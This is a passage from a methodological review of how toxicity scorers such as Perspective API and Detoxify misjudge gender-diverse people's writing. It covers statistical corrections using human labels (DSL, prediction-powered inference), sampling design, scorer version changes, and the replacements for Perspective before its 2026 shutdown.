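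Policies can change language as well. If a platform bans open insults, some users will switch to coded terms, which can mislead researchers because Perspective rates these terms as less toxic than slurs or plain group names. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* found that, for most slurs, replacing an ordinary group name with the slur left a hateful sentence's score about the same or lowered it. A forum could therefore appear to have improved if its users switched from naming a group to using slurs for it.

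TeBlunthuis and colleagues point to another problem when a platform moderates with the same scorer researchers use to measure the outcome. If a forum starts to delete comments with high Perspective scores, the average score of the remaining comments must fall. The toxic comments that Perspective misses stay up, and the measurement misses them again. Jigsaw did not always announce changes to the scorer, and a change between the two periods being compared can also look like a change in behaviour.

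### Gender-critical forums after a ban

In *Beyond Fish and Bicycles*, Balcı, Ling and colleagues (2023) studied what happened after Reddit banned gender-critical forums in June 2020 and many users moved to a new site, ovarit.com. The researchers compared Perspective scores on the two sites and found that transgender people were the main target of hostility on both. They conclude that the ban appears to have increased identity attacks.

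The table shows the share of posts that reached each threshold. The forum r/GenderCritical was the largest of the banned gender-critical forums, and ovarit.com has a channel of the same name.

| Perspective score | All gender-critical forums on Reddit | r/GenderCritical | All of ovarit.com | GenderCritical channel on ovarit.com |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe toxicity, 0.5 or above | 12.6% | 11.82% | 11.63% | 11.83% |
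| Severe toxicity, 0.8 or above | 1.55% | 1.32% | 1.28% | 1.22% |
| Identity attack, 0.5 or above | 24.25% | 24.21% | 25.65% | 25.60% |
| Identity attack, 0.8 or above | 4.63% | 4.45% | 4.14% | 4.64% |

At the threshold of 0.5, identity attacks rose by 1.4 percentage points. At 0.8, which Balcı and colleagues treat as a high score, the direction of the change depends on the comparison. Identity attacks fell from 4.63 to 4.14 per cent between all the forums and the whole new site, but rose from 4.45 to 4.64 per cent between r/GenderCritical and the channel of the same name. The differences are statistically significant, but with 658,962 posts from ovarit.com alone, almost any difference would be significant.

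A small change in what people post about could produce a rise of 1.4 points. In the HateCheck tests, Perspective's identity attack score wrongly flagged 16 per cent of neutral statements about a group and 46 per cent of positive ones at a threshold of 0.5. If forum posts behaved like those short test sentences, nine more neutral statements or three more positive ones in every 100 posts would produce the rise, provided they replaced posts that Perspective would not have flagged. Perspective may also miss calm arguments that trans women are men, which appear on both sites. The data therefore don't establish whether attacks on trans people became more or less common after the ban.

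Balcı and colleagues found a much larger change among "femcels", women who say they cannot find a partner. On Reddit, 11.7 per cent of their posts had an identity attack score of at least 0.5. After a ban on their forums, the share on their new site was 22.7 per cent. Severe toxicity scores of at least 0.5 also became about twice as common. Scoring error would have to grow by around ten percentage points on both measures to explain this, so a real increase is more plausible. However, the study compared communities rather than the same users, and the most hostile members may have been the most likely to move.

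### Selecting posts by their scores

Researchers can also use a score threshold to choose which texts to study. In the Covid-19 collection, 19 per cent of users in the eight pronoun groups list non-binary pronouns. If everyone tweeted equally often and Dorn and colleagues' rates applied, these users would write about 28 per cent of the tweets with a Detoxify score above 0.9. A researcher who collected those tweets to find out who posts toxic messages would overcount non-binary authors if false positives are more common in their tweets. The researcher could find the false positives by reading the selected tweets, but would still miss the toxic tweets that the threshold excluded.

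Hickey and colleagues selected posts that contained a slur or similar term and had a toxicity score of at least 0.7. By this measure, posts with a transphobic slur increased from an average of 115 per week before Musk bought Twitter to 418 per week afterwards. This was by far the largest increase among the three kinds of hate speech they compared, while general activity rose by only 8 per cent.

Their hand check found that 91 of 100 selected posts were harmful, but it covered all slurs together. Posts with the transphobic slur made up about 5 per cent of the weekly total before the purchase and 13 per cent after it, so a random sample of 100 would contain roughly 5 to 13 of them. All nine mistakes could have been posts with this slur, which is plausible because the mistakes included reclaimed slurs and posts by trans sex workers.

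Errors alone are still unlikely to explain such a large increase. If all 115 of the earlier weekly posts were harmful and that number had stayed the same, 72 per cent of the later posts would have to be harmless. Hickey and colleagues also link a surge in April 2023 to a backlash against an advertisement with the trans influencer Dylan Mulvaney, and they excluded the week with the most transphobic posts from the comparison. The result is therefore fairly credible as evidence of an increase, but not as a measure of its exact size.

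Hickey and colleagues collected posts for 25 minutes a day and scaled up the counts, so 115 and 418 posts a week correspond to about two and seven collected posts. Roughly 300 collected posts contain the transphobic slur over the entire period, and one person could read and check them all in a day or two.

Their result for homophobic posts depends more on how the posts are filtered. When they replaced the toxicity score with the identity attack score and left out reposts, the increase was no longer statistically significant. Many of the posts consisted of a username and a slur, which the toxicity score caught but the identity attack score missed. The team also filters out sexual content, a step it introduced in *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) after finding that many high-scoring tweets were pornographic. If the amount of pornography on the platform changed after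 the purchase, the posts that got past this filter would also change the count of hate speech.

### When the errors cancel out

Many researchers know that toxicity scores contain errors but expect the errors to cancel in a comparison. *Is it a Qoincidence?* (2020), a study of the QAnon conspiracy theory on the forum site Voat, acknowledges that Perspective misses misspelled words and is biased against African American English. It defends the scores by saying that it uses them only to compare QAnon posts with other posts on the same site. If Perspective overrates both sets by the same amount, the difference between their average scores is correct.

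This is a good defence where the groups write in similar ways about similar things. *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* adds that, in earlier research on political communities, Perspective was on average about as good as a single human judge, so replacing it with one would not necessarily help. But average accuracy does not show whether the errors differ between groups. In the news comments that TeBlunthuis and colleagues analysed, accuracy was high but there were still systematic errors.

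For many studies, errors in scoring gender-diverse people's writing are too small to matter. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the whole gap of 3.5 percentage points between "he/they/xe" and "she" users is error, and that it applies to all non-binary authors. If 1 per cent of the authors in one forum and 5 per cent in another are non-binary, and everyone posts equally often, the error adds 0.04 × 3.5 = 0.14 percentage points to the difference between the forums, which is negligible in a study that reports a gap of five points. If the shares are 5 and 50 per cent, as they might be when comparing a general forum with a queer one, the error adds about 1.6 points.

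Experiments offer further protection because random assignment gives the treatment and control groups similar proportions of gender-diverse people and similar writing styles, so the scorer's errors should initially be about the same in both. The errors can diverge if the treatment changes people's wording more than their hostility. For example, a message asking users not to swear would lower the scores of friendly posts that usually contain profanity, and the experiment could record a fall in toxicity even if nobody had become less hostile.

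## Correcting the estimates with human labels

Researchers can remove a scorer's systematic errors from a comparison without reading every text. They have people label a random sample of each group's texts, work out how far the scores in that sample are off on average, and adjust the group's average by that amount:

corrected average = (average score of all texts) + (average of label − score over the labelled texts).

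A label is 1 for a toxic text and 0 for a harmless one. The score can be the raw number, or it can be 1 for texts above a threshold and 0 for those below it.

In the invented example from earlier sections, 2 per cent of the texts in groups A and B are toxic, and the scorer correctly marks 70 per cent of these. It also wrongly marks 0.5 per cent of A's harmless texts and 2 per cent of B's, so the measured shares are 1.89 and 3.36 per cent. A random sample of 2,000 texts from group B would contain, on average, 12 toxic texts that the scorer missed and 39.2 harmless ones that it marked. Subtracting each text's score from its human label and averaging the results gives (12 − 39.2)/2,000, or −1.36 percentage points. Adding this to B's measured share gives the true 2 per cent. For group A, the same calculation adds 0.11 percentage points.

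Each group needs its own correction. If researchers pooled the two samples, they would find scores about 0.63 points too high on average. Subtracting 0.63 from both groups would leave the false gap of 1.47 points unchanged.

Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the difference estimator. Three methods from 2023 apply the same idea to regressions.

### Three ways to correct a regression

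Maximum likelihood adjustment, the method of TeBlunthuis and colleagues, fits two models at once. The main model gives the probability that a text is toxic, depending on the author's group and any other explanatory variables. The error model gives the probability that the scorer marks a text, depending on the same variables and on whether the text is really toxic. A labelled text contributes the product of the two probabilities to the likelihood, which measures how well the models fit the data. An unlabelled text could be toxic or harmless, so it contributes the sum of both possibilities:

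P(toxic) · P(mark | toxic) + P(harmless) · P(mark | harmless),

where "mark" stands for what the scorer did with the text. A program then searches for the values that make the likelihood as large as possible. With two groups and no other variables, this amounts to estimating the scorer's error rates in each group and solving the earlier formula for the true share:

*p* = (*m* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

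For group B, this is (3.36 − 2) / (70 − 2), or 2 per cent. The method assumes that the human labels are correct and that the error model includes every variable that matters. When TeBlunthuis and colleagues left a relevant variable out of the error model in a simulation, the estimate stayed biased.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, propose design-based supervised learning (DSL), which gives every text an adjusted label:

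1. The researchers choose each text's probability *π* of being labelled, which must be known and above zero, and draw the sample accordingly.
2. They train a model to predict the human label from the score, the author's group and anything else that helps. They divide the texts into several parts (five in the experiments) and predict each part with a model that has not seen its labels.
3. An unlabelled text gets the prediction *g* as its adjusted label. A labelled text gets *g* + (label − *g*)/*π*.
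4. They run the regression on the adjusted labels.

For example, the model might predict a 10 per cent chance of toxicity for each text in a group where 20 per cent are toxic. If people label one in 50, an unlabelled text gets 0.10. A labelled text gets 0.10 + 50 × 0.90 = 45.1 if it is toxic and 0.10 − 50 × 0.10 = −4.9 if it is harmless. These values make no sense for single texts, but the average across all the texts is 0.20, the true share. DSL therefore needs no assumption about the model's errors, but it does assume that the labels are correct and requires the whole collection to be available when the researchers draw the sample.

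Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the formula at the beginning of this section. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, calculate its standard error as

√( variance of (label − score) / *n* + variance of score / *N* ),

with *n* labelled and *N* unlabelled texts. For a regression, they apply the same correction to the equations that define the coefficients. In its basic form, PPI assumes that the labelled texts are a random sample from the same population as the rest, and that nobody trained the scorer on them. It makes no assumption about how accurate the scorer is.

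TeBlunthuis and colleagues offer an R package for making such corrections, misclassificationmodels, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists others, including ppi_py for Python. The guide describes ppi_py as assuming classical measurement error (random noise around the true value), but PPI does not need that assumption.

### Tests of the methods

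TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested their method on the simulated outcome with systematic misclassification described in the previous section, where the classifier was 73 per cent accurate. They varied the number of texts from 1,000 to 10,000 and the number of labels from 100 to 400. Only maximum likelihood adjustment both used the classifier efficiently and converged on the true coefficients. Multiple imputation, which repeatedly fills in the missing labels with plausible values, did not, and neither did a method that uses only the classifier's overall error rates. Analysing the labelled texts alone also gave correct results on average, and maximum likelihood adjustment was much more precise than this only when the collection was large.

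The gain from a correction depends on the quality of the automatic labels. Egami and colleagues used the language model GPT-3 to sort bills in the US Congress by topic, then regressed the topic on traits of the legislators who proposed them. In a balanced set of bills, GPT-3 labelled 68 per cent correctly, and DSL reduced the typical error of the coefficients by 14 per cent compared with using human labels alone. When they first gave GPT-3 five examples, the reduction was 31 per cent.

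They also estimated the toxic share of a set of 500 texts using a language model that was right for only 57 per cent of them. Its uncorrected estimate was wrong by 35 percentage points. With 100 human labels, DSL removed this bias, and about 95 per cent of its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value, as they should. But DSL's typical error was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the labels alone, so using the model improved the estimate very little.

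*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared DSL and PPI on four datasets, using automatic labels from four models. On average, both methods gave estimates closer to the result of labelling every text than human labels alone did, and DSL came closest. But on one dataset DSL did worse than human labels alone, and the researchers could not find out why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 human labels.

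### Why high accuracy is not enough

In the invented example, the scorer classifies 98.9 per cent of A's texts and 97.4 per cent of B's correctly, yet it produces a false gap of 78 per cent between the groups. Because toxic texts are rare, accuracy mostly reflects the share of harmless texts, and a scorer that never marked a text as toxic would be 98 per cent accurate.

Accuracy doesn't show which texts the scorer gets wrong. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, 90 per cent of the automatic labels were correct, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only 40 per cent of the time. The F1 score has the same weakness, since two scorers can have the same F1 score even when only one makes errors that depend on gender.

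TeBlunthuis and colleagues made the errors in a simulated outcome depend increasingly on an explanatory variable, and the bias in the uncorrected estimate went from negative to positive. At some point in between, the bias must have been zero despite the systematic errors. They recommend testing for systematic errors directly. For a study of gender and toxicity, this means fitting the error model with and without gender and checking whether gender improves the fit.

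### What 2,000 labels can achieve

With 2,000 random labels per group and no scorer, the standard error of each group's toxic share is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 2,000), or 0.31 percentage points. With the simple correction, the standard error depends on how often the label and the scorer's mark disagree, which is for 1.1 per cent of A's texts and 2.6 per cent of B's. If each group has enough texts that the average score is practically exact, adding the scorer lowers the standard error to 0.23 points for A but raises it to 0.36 for B.

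Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the scorer a weight *λ*:

average label + *λ* · (average score of all texts − average score of the labelled texts).

Setting *λ* = 1 gives the simple correction, and setting *λ* = 0 ignores the scorer. For a very large collection, the best *λ* is the covariance of label and score divided by the variance of the score. When the scorer only marks texts or leaves them unmarked, this equals the share of marked texts that are toxic minus the share of unmarked texts that are toxic. It is 0.73 for group A and 0.41 for group B.

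The table gives the standard errors in percentage points. The last row uses a different sampling plan, explained below.

| Method, with 2,000 labels per group | Group A | Group B | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Simple correction | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Correction with the best weight | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| More labels for marked texts | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

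The simple correction does more harm than good when the best weight is below one half, which is roughly when most of the marked texts are harmless. That may be common in ordinary discussions. In the election tweets of Vidgen and colleagues, only about one in five with a Perspective score near 0.7 was toxic.

For this simple comparison, maximum likelihood adjustment and DSL would be about as precise as the method in the third row, because both also estimate how informative a mark is in each group. The methods differ more in regressions with many variables, where maximum likelihood adjustment, unlike DSL, depends on a correct error model.

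The labels alone would be enough to show that the gap in this example is false, because their 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is about ±0.9 points and the false gap is 1.47 points. TeBlunthuis and colleagues advise researchers to analyse the human labels first and to use a classifier only if the result is too imprecise. At 20 seconds per text, labelling 2,000 texts takes about 11 hours. However, no method in the table would reliably detect a real difference of half a point.

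### Choosing which texts to label

The first rule is to draw a separate sample from each gender group. A random sample of 2,000 users from the eight pronoun groups in Dorn and colleagues' collection would contain only about one who lists "he/they/xe". *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) found in simulations that correcting each subset separately gave much narrower intervals than a single correction when the size of the errors or the amount of noise differed between subsets.

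Within each group, researchers can get a more precise estimate by labeling a larger share of the high-scoring texts than of the rest. A random sample of 2,000 texts from group A contains only about 38 that the scorer marked. Neyman allocation divides the labels between marked and unmarked texts in proportion to the size of each subset times the standard deviation of its labels. Because labels vary more among marked texts, in the example they receive about 195 of A's 2,000 labels and 358 of B's, which gives the last row of the table. The estimate for A is then as precise as one from labels for about 5,500 randomly chosen texts without a scorer.

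If half of the labels went to marked texts, the standard errors would rise again to 0.24 and 0.25 points, because the sample would contain too few unmarked texts. About 6 in 1,000 unmarked texts are toxic, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from them. If researchers label only texts above a threshold, they learn nothing about the attacks that the scorer missed, and none of the three methods can correct for them.

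Unequal sampling is valid only if researchers record each text's probability of being sampled and weight its label by the inverse of that probability. Suppose group B has 500,000 texts, and researchers label 358 of the 16,800 marked texts and 1,642 of the rest. Each labelled text then represents about 47 texts if it was marked and 294 if it was not. Without these weights, the sample would greatly exaggerate B's toxicity. DSL uses the sampling probabilities directly, while basic PPI needs an extension to use them. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents a software library that draws samples by Neyman allocation, or according to the cost of each label, and returns the sampling probabilities when they are unequal.

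Neyman allocation requires an estimate of how much the labels vary, which researchers don't have before they start. They can label in waves, as *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) proposes, and use the labels from one wave to set the sampling probabilities for the next.

The labelled texts should also come from as many authors as possible, because a scorer that mis-scores one of a person's jokes will probably mis-score the next. If 2,000 labels come from 50 people and the scorer's errors on two texts by the same person correlate at 0.05, the standard error is 1.7 times as large as for independent texts. *LUCID* (2026), a study of how language models reason about mathematics, found that standard errors tripled after accounting for steps that came from the same problem. Studies of tweets likewise need to cluster standard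 errors by author.

A study should report the errors by group. The most useful figures are the shares of marked and unmarked texts that are toxic in each group, with confidence intervals. The intervals are needed because a random sample of 2,000 texts contains only about 40 toxic ones, so if the estimated true positive rate is 70 per cent, the actual rate could easily be 56 or 84. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend publishing the corrected and uncorrected results side by side.

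### Labels made by language models

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts, and these labels need the same correction as toxicity scores. The choice of prompt adds a risk. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) cites a replication of 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, in which a few rewordings of the prompt were enough to make any result statistically significant. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) compares two groups of texts, once with a language model's labels and once with human labels. One error it looks for is a significant difference that has opposite directions in the two comparisons. In a study of pronoun groups, this error would make the wrong group appear more toxic.

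Automatic labels help most when there are few human labels. In a test by *LUCID*, DSL with 200 human labels reduced the error of the regression coefficients more than sevenfold compared with the human labels alone. With about 1,200 human labels, the two methods were equally accurate, and with several thousand, the human labels alone were slightly better. These figures come from labelled steps in mathematical solutions, so they may be quite different for toxicity.

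Several newer methods are designed to keep poor automatic labels from reducing precision. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) recalibrates the predictions before using them, and *Surrogate-Powered Inference* (2025) combines a similar safeguard with a guided choice of which texts to label.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) presents a method that needs no correct human labels. It combines at least three imperfect labels for each text, for example from different families of language models. It estimates each model's error rates, which may vary with features of the text, from the pattern of agreement among the labels. The method depends on the assumption that, among texts with the same true label and observed features, the models' errors are independent of one another.

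That assumption is doubtful for the texts of gender-diverse people. If all three models wrongly label mock insults as toxic, their agreement looks like evidence of toxicity. Perspective and Detoxify would be a particularly bad pair, since both were trained on Jigsaw's labels. Egami and Shin suggest including detailed measures of the text's content and style, which would help if those measures captured what the models have in common. Researchers can test the assumption if they have more than three sets of labels, but a small number of human labels would test it more directly.

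### What a correction cannot do

Corrected estimates reflect the toxicity judgments of the people who label the sample instead of the scorer's, including any mistakes those people make about reclaimed slurs. Researchers therefore have to decide whose labels to use, since this choice can't be settled statistically.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, measured how much imperfect labels can bias an estimate. They used about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages that crowd workers had rated for personal attacks, and estimated how much less often logged-in editors make such attacks than editors who are not logged in. They treated a statistical combination of ratings from a separate panel of crowd workers as the truth. By this standard, the odds that a comment was an attack were 0.24 times as high for logged-in editors as for others.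 The ratio was 0.36 with an automatic classifier and 0.34 with DSL using two ordinary raters' combined labels, so almost all of the bias remained. Combining raters' labels helps little when the raters make errors on the same difficult texts.

The proposed method has three tiers. The classifier scores every text, ordinary raters label a random sample, and an expert labels a random part of that sample, in which texts the raters disagreed on are more likely to be included. One correction adjusts the raters' labels towards the expert's, and a second adjusts the classifier's scores towards the corrected labels. In the Wikipedia test, this removed nearly all of the bias and gave an error 15 per cent smaller than using the expert's labels alone. The reference panel served as the expert in this test, so the result does not show whether real experts would be right.

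In a study of pronoun groups, members of the public could label the texts first, and gender-diverse annotators could make the final decisions. The annotators must also review some texts on which the public raters agree, because outsiders may agree on a wrong reading. Chew and Williams suggest labelling 10 to 20 per cent of a collection and sending 10 to 25 per cent of those labels to an expert. For Dorn and colleagues' 3.9 million tweets, that would mean at least 390,000 labels. The number of labels matters more than the percentage, so researchers with large collections can safely label a much smaller share.

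A comparison by gender also requires each author's gender, or a stand-in such as pronouns. With pronouns, a correction can give the right average for the "she" group, but it will not show errors specific to the transgender women in that group. A study without gender information can still correct a comparison between two forums if it labels a random sample from each. Using one forum's error rates to correct the other would be risky, because the forums may have different shares of gender-diverse users.

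Very small groups remain a problem even with perfect labels. If 2 per cent of a group's texts are toxic, a sample of 200 labelled texts will include about four toxic ones, and more than a third of samples of 50 would include none. In those samples, the labels alone would give an estimate of zero with a standard error of zero. The weighted correction would give the same result, because it would set the scorer's weight to zero.

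The weight is also hard to estimate from few labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that PPI++ can be less precise than labels alone when the sample is small and the scorer is weak, although its developers had described it as always at least as good. For data that follow a bell curve, PPI++ is more precise only if the correlation between scores and labels exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.14 for 50 labels. Toxicity labels are far from a bell curve, so the threshold for them will differ. The paper also finds that confidence intervals tend to be too narrow when researchers use the same labels to choose the weight and to estimate the average. Splitting the labels in half and using each half to choose the weight for the other avoids this but requires a somewhat better scorer.

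A group of 30 authors may have written 30,000 tweets, but labelling more of these tweets adds little once each author's habits are clear. Researchers could combine several small pronoun groups and report one corrected average, which would be more precise but could hide differences between the groups.

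## Choosing a scorer when versions change and Perspective API closes

A correction based on human labels is made for one version of a scorer and may fail for the next. Jigsaw retrained Perspective API over the years without letting researchers choose a version, and it will shut the service down at the end of 2026. After that, anyone measuring toxicity in gender-diverse people's texts will need another scorer, which will have its own errors.

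### The same texts, scored twice

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how much Perspective's scores had changed by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts. Developers use this collection of about 99,000 sentence openings, taken from web pages, to test whether language models produce toxic text. The number of openings scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 when the collection's makers scored them, before September 2020, to 11,676 in February 2023. About 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The paper reports a 49 per cent fall in the number of toxic openings, but its counts give 46 per cent.

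The share of the collection scored as toxic therefore fell from 22 to 12 per cent, although the texts were the same. A study that scored one group's posts in 2020 and another's in 2023 could find the first group almost twice as toxic even if both had written the same things.

Some scores changed greatly. The score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" dropped from 0.87 to 0.01. Most of the largest increases were for openings that contain a vulgar word inside a longer one. For example, an opening about "assloads of animated shorts" rose from 0.14 to 0.60. The character-based model that Jigsaw introduced in 2022 probably explains these increases. Words such as "black", "white" and "sex" were common in the openings that dropped below the threshold.

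Changes like these can affect one group of authors more than another. A new version that reacts less to identity terms will lower scores most for people who write about identity, while one that recognises inventive swearing the old version missed will raise scores most for people who swear that way. An update could therefore widen, narrow or reverse a gap between pronoun groups, and the overall change in scores is not enough to predict which.

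Researchers can detect some errors without human labels by scoring the same texts with two versions. The texts' true toxicity stays the same, so if the gap between two groups changes, at least one version must have measured it wrongly. Researchers can't tell which one from the scores alone. In the invented example from earlier sections, group A's measured toxic share is 1.89 per cent and group B's is 3.36 per cent. Suppose an update lowers B's figure to 1.89 per cent and leaves A's unchanged. The new version may have stopped overrating B's harmless texts. But if 4.12 per cent of B's texts are really toxic, it may instead be missing more of them, with its detection rate falling from 70 to 34 per cent. The gap disappears in both cases, but the scorer has improved only in the first.

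Pozzobon and colleagues also found that updates to Perspective changed comparisons as well as overall scores. HELM, a public benchmark, ranks language models partly by how often Perspective scores their output as toxic. Rescoring the output of 37 models in April 2023 changed the results of 13 and the ranks of 24. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place, although the benchmark was less than six months old. In a separate comparison of methods for making language models less toxic, rescoring made one method look worse relative to the others and another look better. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement explaining the changes, and Jigsaw had told users that it could not notify them of every update.

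### Why Perspective is closing

Jigsaw says it is ending Perspective API on 31 December 2026 because advances in AI have reduced demand for a standalone tool of this kind and because its mission is shifting to new challenges. It offers no direct help with moving to another service and points only to "various tools" that Perspective inspired. It stopped accepting requests for access or larger quotas after February 2026, so in the final weeks only people who already have access can use the API to score text.

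Research use of Perspective doesn't reflect the low demand that Jigsaw describes. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed, 83 used Perspective as a baseline for testing other classifiers, 61 used it to grade language models, 50 used it to measure online discourse, and 29 used it to filter training data. The other 18 critiqued the tool. Hartmann and colleagues say Perspective became popular because it was free and easy to use, Google had a strong reputation, and other researchers already used it, none of which depends on its accuracy for the people being studied.

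### Disparities that nobody outside could explain

Hartmann and colleagues mainly complain that researchers could measure Perspective's disparities but not explain them. If a scorer overrates the toxicity of a group's writing, the cause may be who rated the training comments, what instructions the raters had, or which comments they saw. Jigsaw published some of its training data and instructions, but not the raters' demographics or full documentation of the data behind the later service, so outsiders couldn't separate these causes.

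Even the rater instructions that became public differ from Jigsaw's official definition of toxicity. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, while its raters could call a comment toxic for either reason alone. A friendly insult between two trans women could therefore count as toxic under the instructions but not under the definition. Someone who found a high score for it would not know whether the model had made an error or had correctly reproduced the raters' judgments.

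The clearest unexplained group difference is between languages. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2025) found that Perspective gives German texts much higher toxicity scores than texts in other languages. In random tweets from 11 European countries, the median score was 0.075 in the German-speaking countries and 0.023 elsewhere. People in the German-speaking countries might post ruder tweets, so this difference, like the score gap between pronoun groups, could come from the tweets or from the scorer.

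To test whether Perspective overrates German text, Nogara and colleagues machine-translated German tweets about Covid-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The median toxicity score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. Italian tweets kept about the same scores when translated into English, which suggests that translation hadn't simply softened the insults, and their scores rose when they were translated into German. The higher German scores are therefore very probably an error. The error has large effects at the thresholds researchers use. With a threshold of 0.7, a moderator would remove ten times more tweets using the German scores than using the English ones.

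Nogara and colleagues also found that the difference between a tweet's German and English scores tended to be larger when its German score was high, with a correlation of 0.9. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because the difference is calculated from the German score. The correlation therefore gives weaker support than the translations do to the claim that Perspective exaggerates toxicity most for the worst tweets.

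They could not find the cause. Umlauts made no difference, and no particular words accounted for the abnormal scores. Ten exact values made up more than 10 per cent of scores for tweets from German-speaking countries, which suggests a fault inside the model. The problem appeared in scores from both September 2022 and late 2023, so it lasted at least a year in a service that publishers and researchers used daily.

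Dorn and colleagues found a gap between pronoun groups comparable to the higher German median, but nobody has run a test comparable to the translation. Researchers could rewrite a sample of tweets in plain English and have raters confirm that each new version is as hostile as the original. If the gap between groups then disappeared, the original wording would be the likely cause. This would take far more work than machine translation, and the raters would again have to decide what a mock insult means.

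### The archive of 5.9 million scores

Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 public datasets with Perspective between 22 May and 28 August 2026 and released the results. Perspective returned scores for 5.9 million of about 6.2 million texts. Each record has an identifier, the time of the query, and scores for toxicity and five narrower attributes. The records have no version number because Perspective never provided one. The archive also leaves out the texts, so researchers have to fetch them from the original datasets, and some posts may no longer exist.

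Several of the archived datasets include text about gender-diverse people. The archive contains Dixon and colleagues' template sentences, so researchers should be able to check whether the 2026 version still scored harmless sentences with "transgender" high and those with "nonbinary" low. It also contains nearly 2 million news comments from the collection that Borkan and colleagues describe, including some that human raters marked as mentioning transgender people. Anyone can calculate false positive and false negative rates for those comments without querying Perspective. The archive also includes HateCheck, which has cases about trans people, and 35,491 texts from *Lost in Moderation*.

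The archive also includes RealToxicityPrompts. Comparing its 2026 scores with the original 2020 scores and those of Pozzobon and colleagues from 2023 would show whether scores for the same texts kept falling. The archive's German datasets could help show whether Jigsaw ever fixed the fault that Nogara and colleagues reported.

The archive is much less useful for texts *by* gender-diverse people. It contains neither the tweets from the pronoun groups that Dorn and colleagues studied nor QueerReclaimLex, their collection of sentences with slurs. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to use Perspective to score a new sample of non-binary users' posts or to test how replacing "she" with "they" changes a sentence's score. A researcher could train a model to imitate the archived scores, but it would be least reliable for kinds of language that the archive hardly covers. Researchers who still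 have access could score QueerReclaimLex and a small set of sentences with swapped pronouns before the end of December.

Researchers also can't use an archived score to confirm what an older study measured. If a 2019 paper reported a gap and the 2026 scores show none, the paper may contain a mistake or Jigsaw may have changed the model. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the archive only as a fixed reference for historical comparison, and using human labels for new evaluations where possible.

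### Ten requirements for a successor

From Perspective's failures, Hartmann and colleagues derive ten requirements for a tool that researchers would own themselves. The first five are technical and the rest concern governance:

1. Record the model, data and metric behind every result, and give each version a name that papers can cite.
2. State what the tool measures and where that stops applying.
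3. Accept information about the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation.
4. Return a score that reflects how much people agree.
5. Test and report accuracy separately for each language.
6. Keep the tool open-source, independent of companies and separate from the systems it evaluates.
7. Open the model, its training data and the annotation rules to outside audit.
8. Define toxicity together with the affected communities, and preserve their disagreements.
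9. Let independent auditors check the tool continuously, and publish what they find and what changed as a result.
10. Spread the funding, so that no single funder's exit can end the service.

The seventh requirement would make it possible to explain a disparity. If non-binary users' jokes scored too high, researchers could look up similar comments in the training data and see who had rated them. The ninth would help researchers find such errors, since the audits are meant to cover demographic groups.

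The third requirement is the hardest to meet for gender-diverse people. A tool would need such information to recognise reclaimed slurs and misgendering, but storing it could endanger the people concerned. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but don't resolve it. They have not built such a tool or estimated its cost. As a first step, they ask three scholarly associations to set up a permanent working group, and they ask Jigsaw to release the old models and annotation guidelines.

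### Comparing the replacements

So much evidence exists against Perspective partly because Jigsaw was unusually open, publishing training data, descriptions of its models and its own tests for bias. Hartmann and colleagues caution that the amount of criticism doesn't mean Perspective is worse than competitors that nobody can inspect, and that their review may under-represent the cases in which it worked well. A replacement may have no known bias against non-binary people only because nobody has tested it for that bias.

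| Replacement | Can researchers keep the version they used? | Who decides what counts as toxic or harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Yes, by saving the model file | Jigsaw's raters, through the training labels |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Only while OpenAI offers that version | OpenAI, in fixed categories |
| Open guard models | Yes, by saving the model file and the prompt | The developer's list of harms or a written policy |
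| General language models | Yes if downloadable, otherwise only while the company offers them | Whoever writes the prompt |

**Detoxify** is the easiest replacement for a study that needs continuity, because a saved copy will give the same scores in ten years. It keeps Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, but its training comments are public, so researchers can at least count how often "nonbinary" occurs in them and check how raters judged those comments. The closure of Perspective doesn't affect Dorn and colleagues' scores for pronoun groups, which came from Detoxify.

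**OpenAI's moderation service**, like Perspective, is free and depends on one company. It scores categories such as hate and harassment but not general rudeness, so switching to it changes what a study measures. Hartmann and colleagues criticise it for offering a single name, "omni-moderation-latest", because the model behind that name can change. However, OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* lists a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, which researchers using the service should request and report. OpenAI also warns in its guide that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, and that rules based on its scores may need recalibration.

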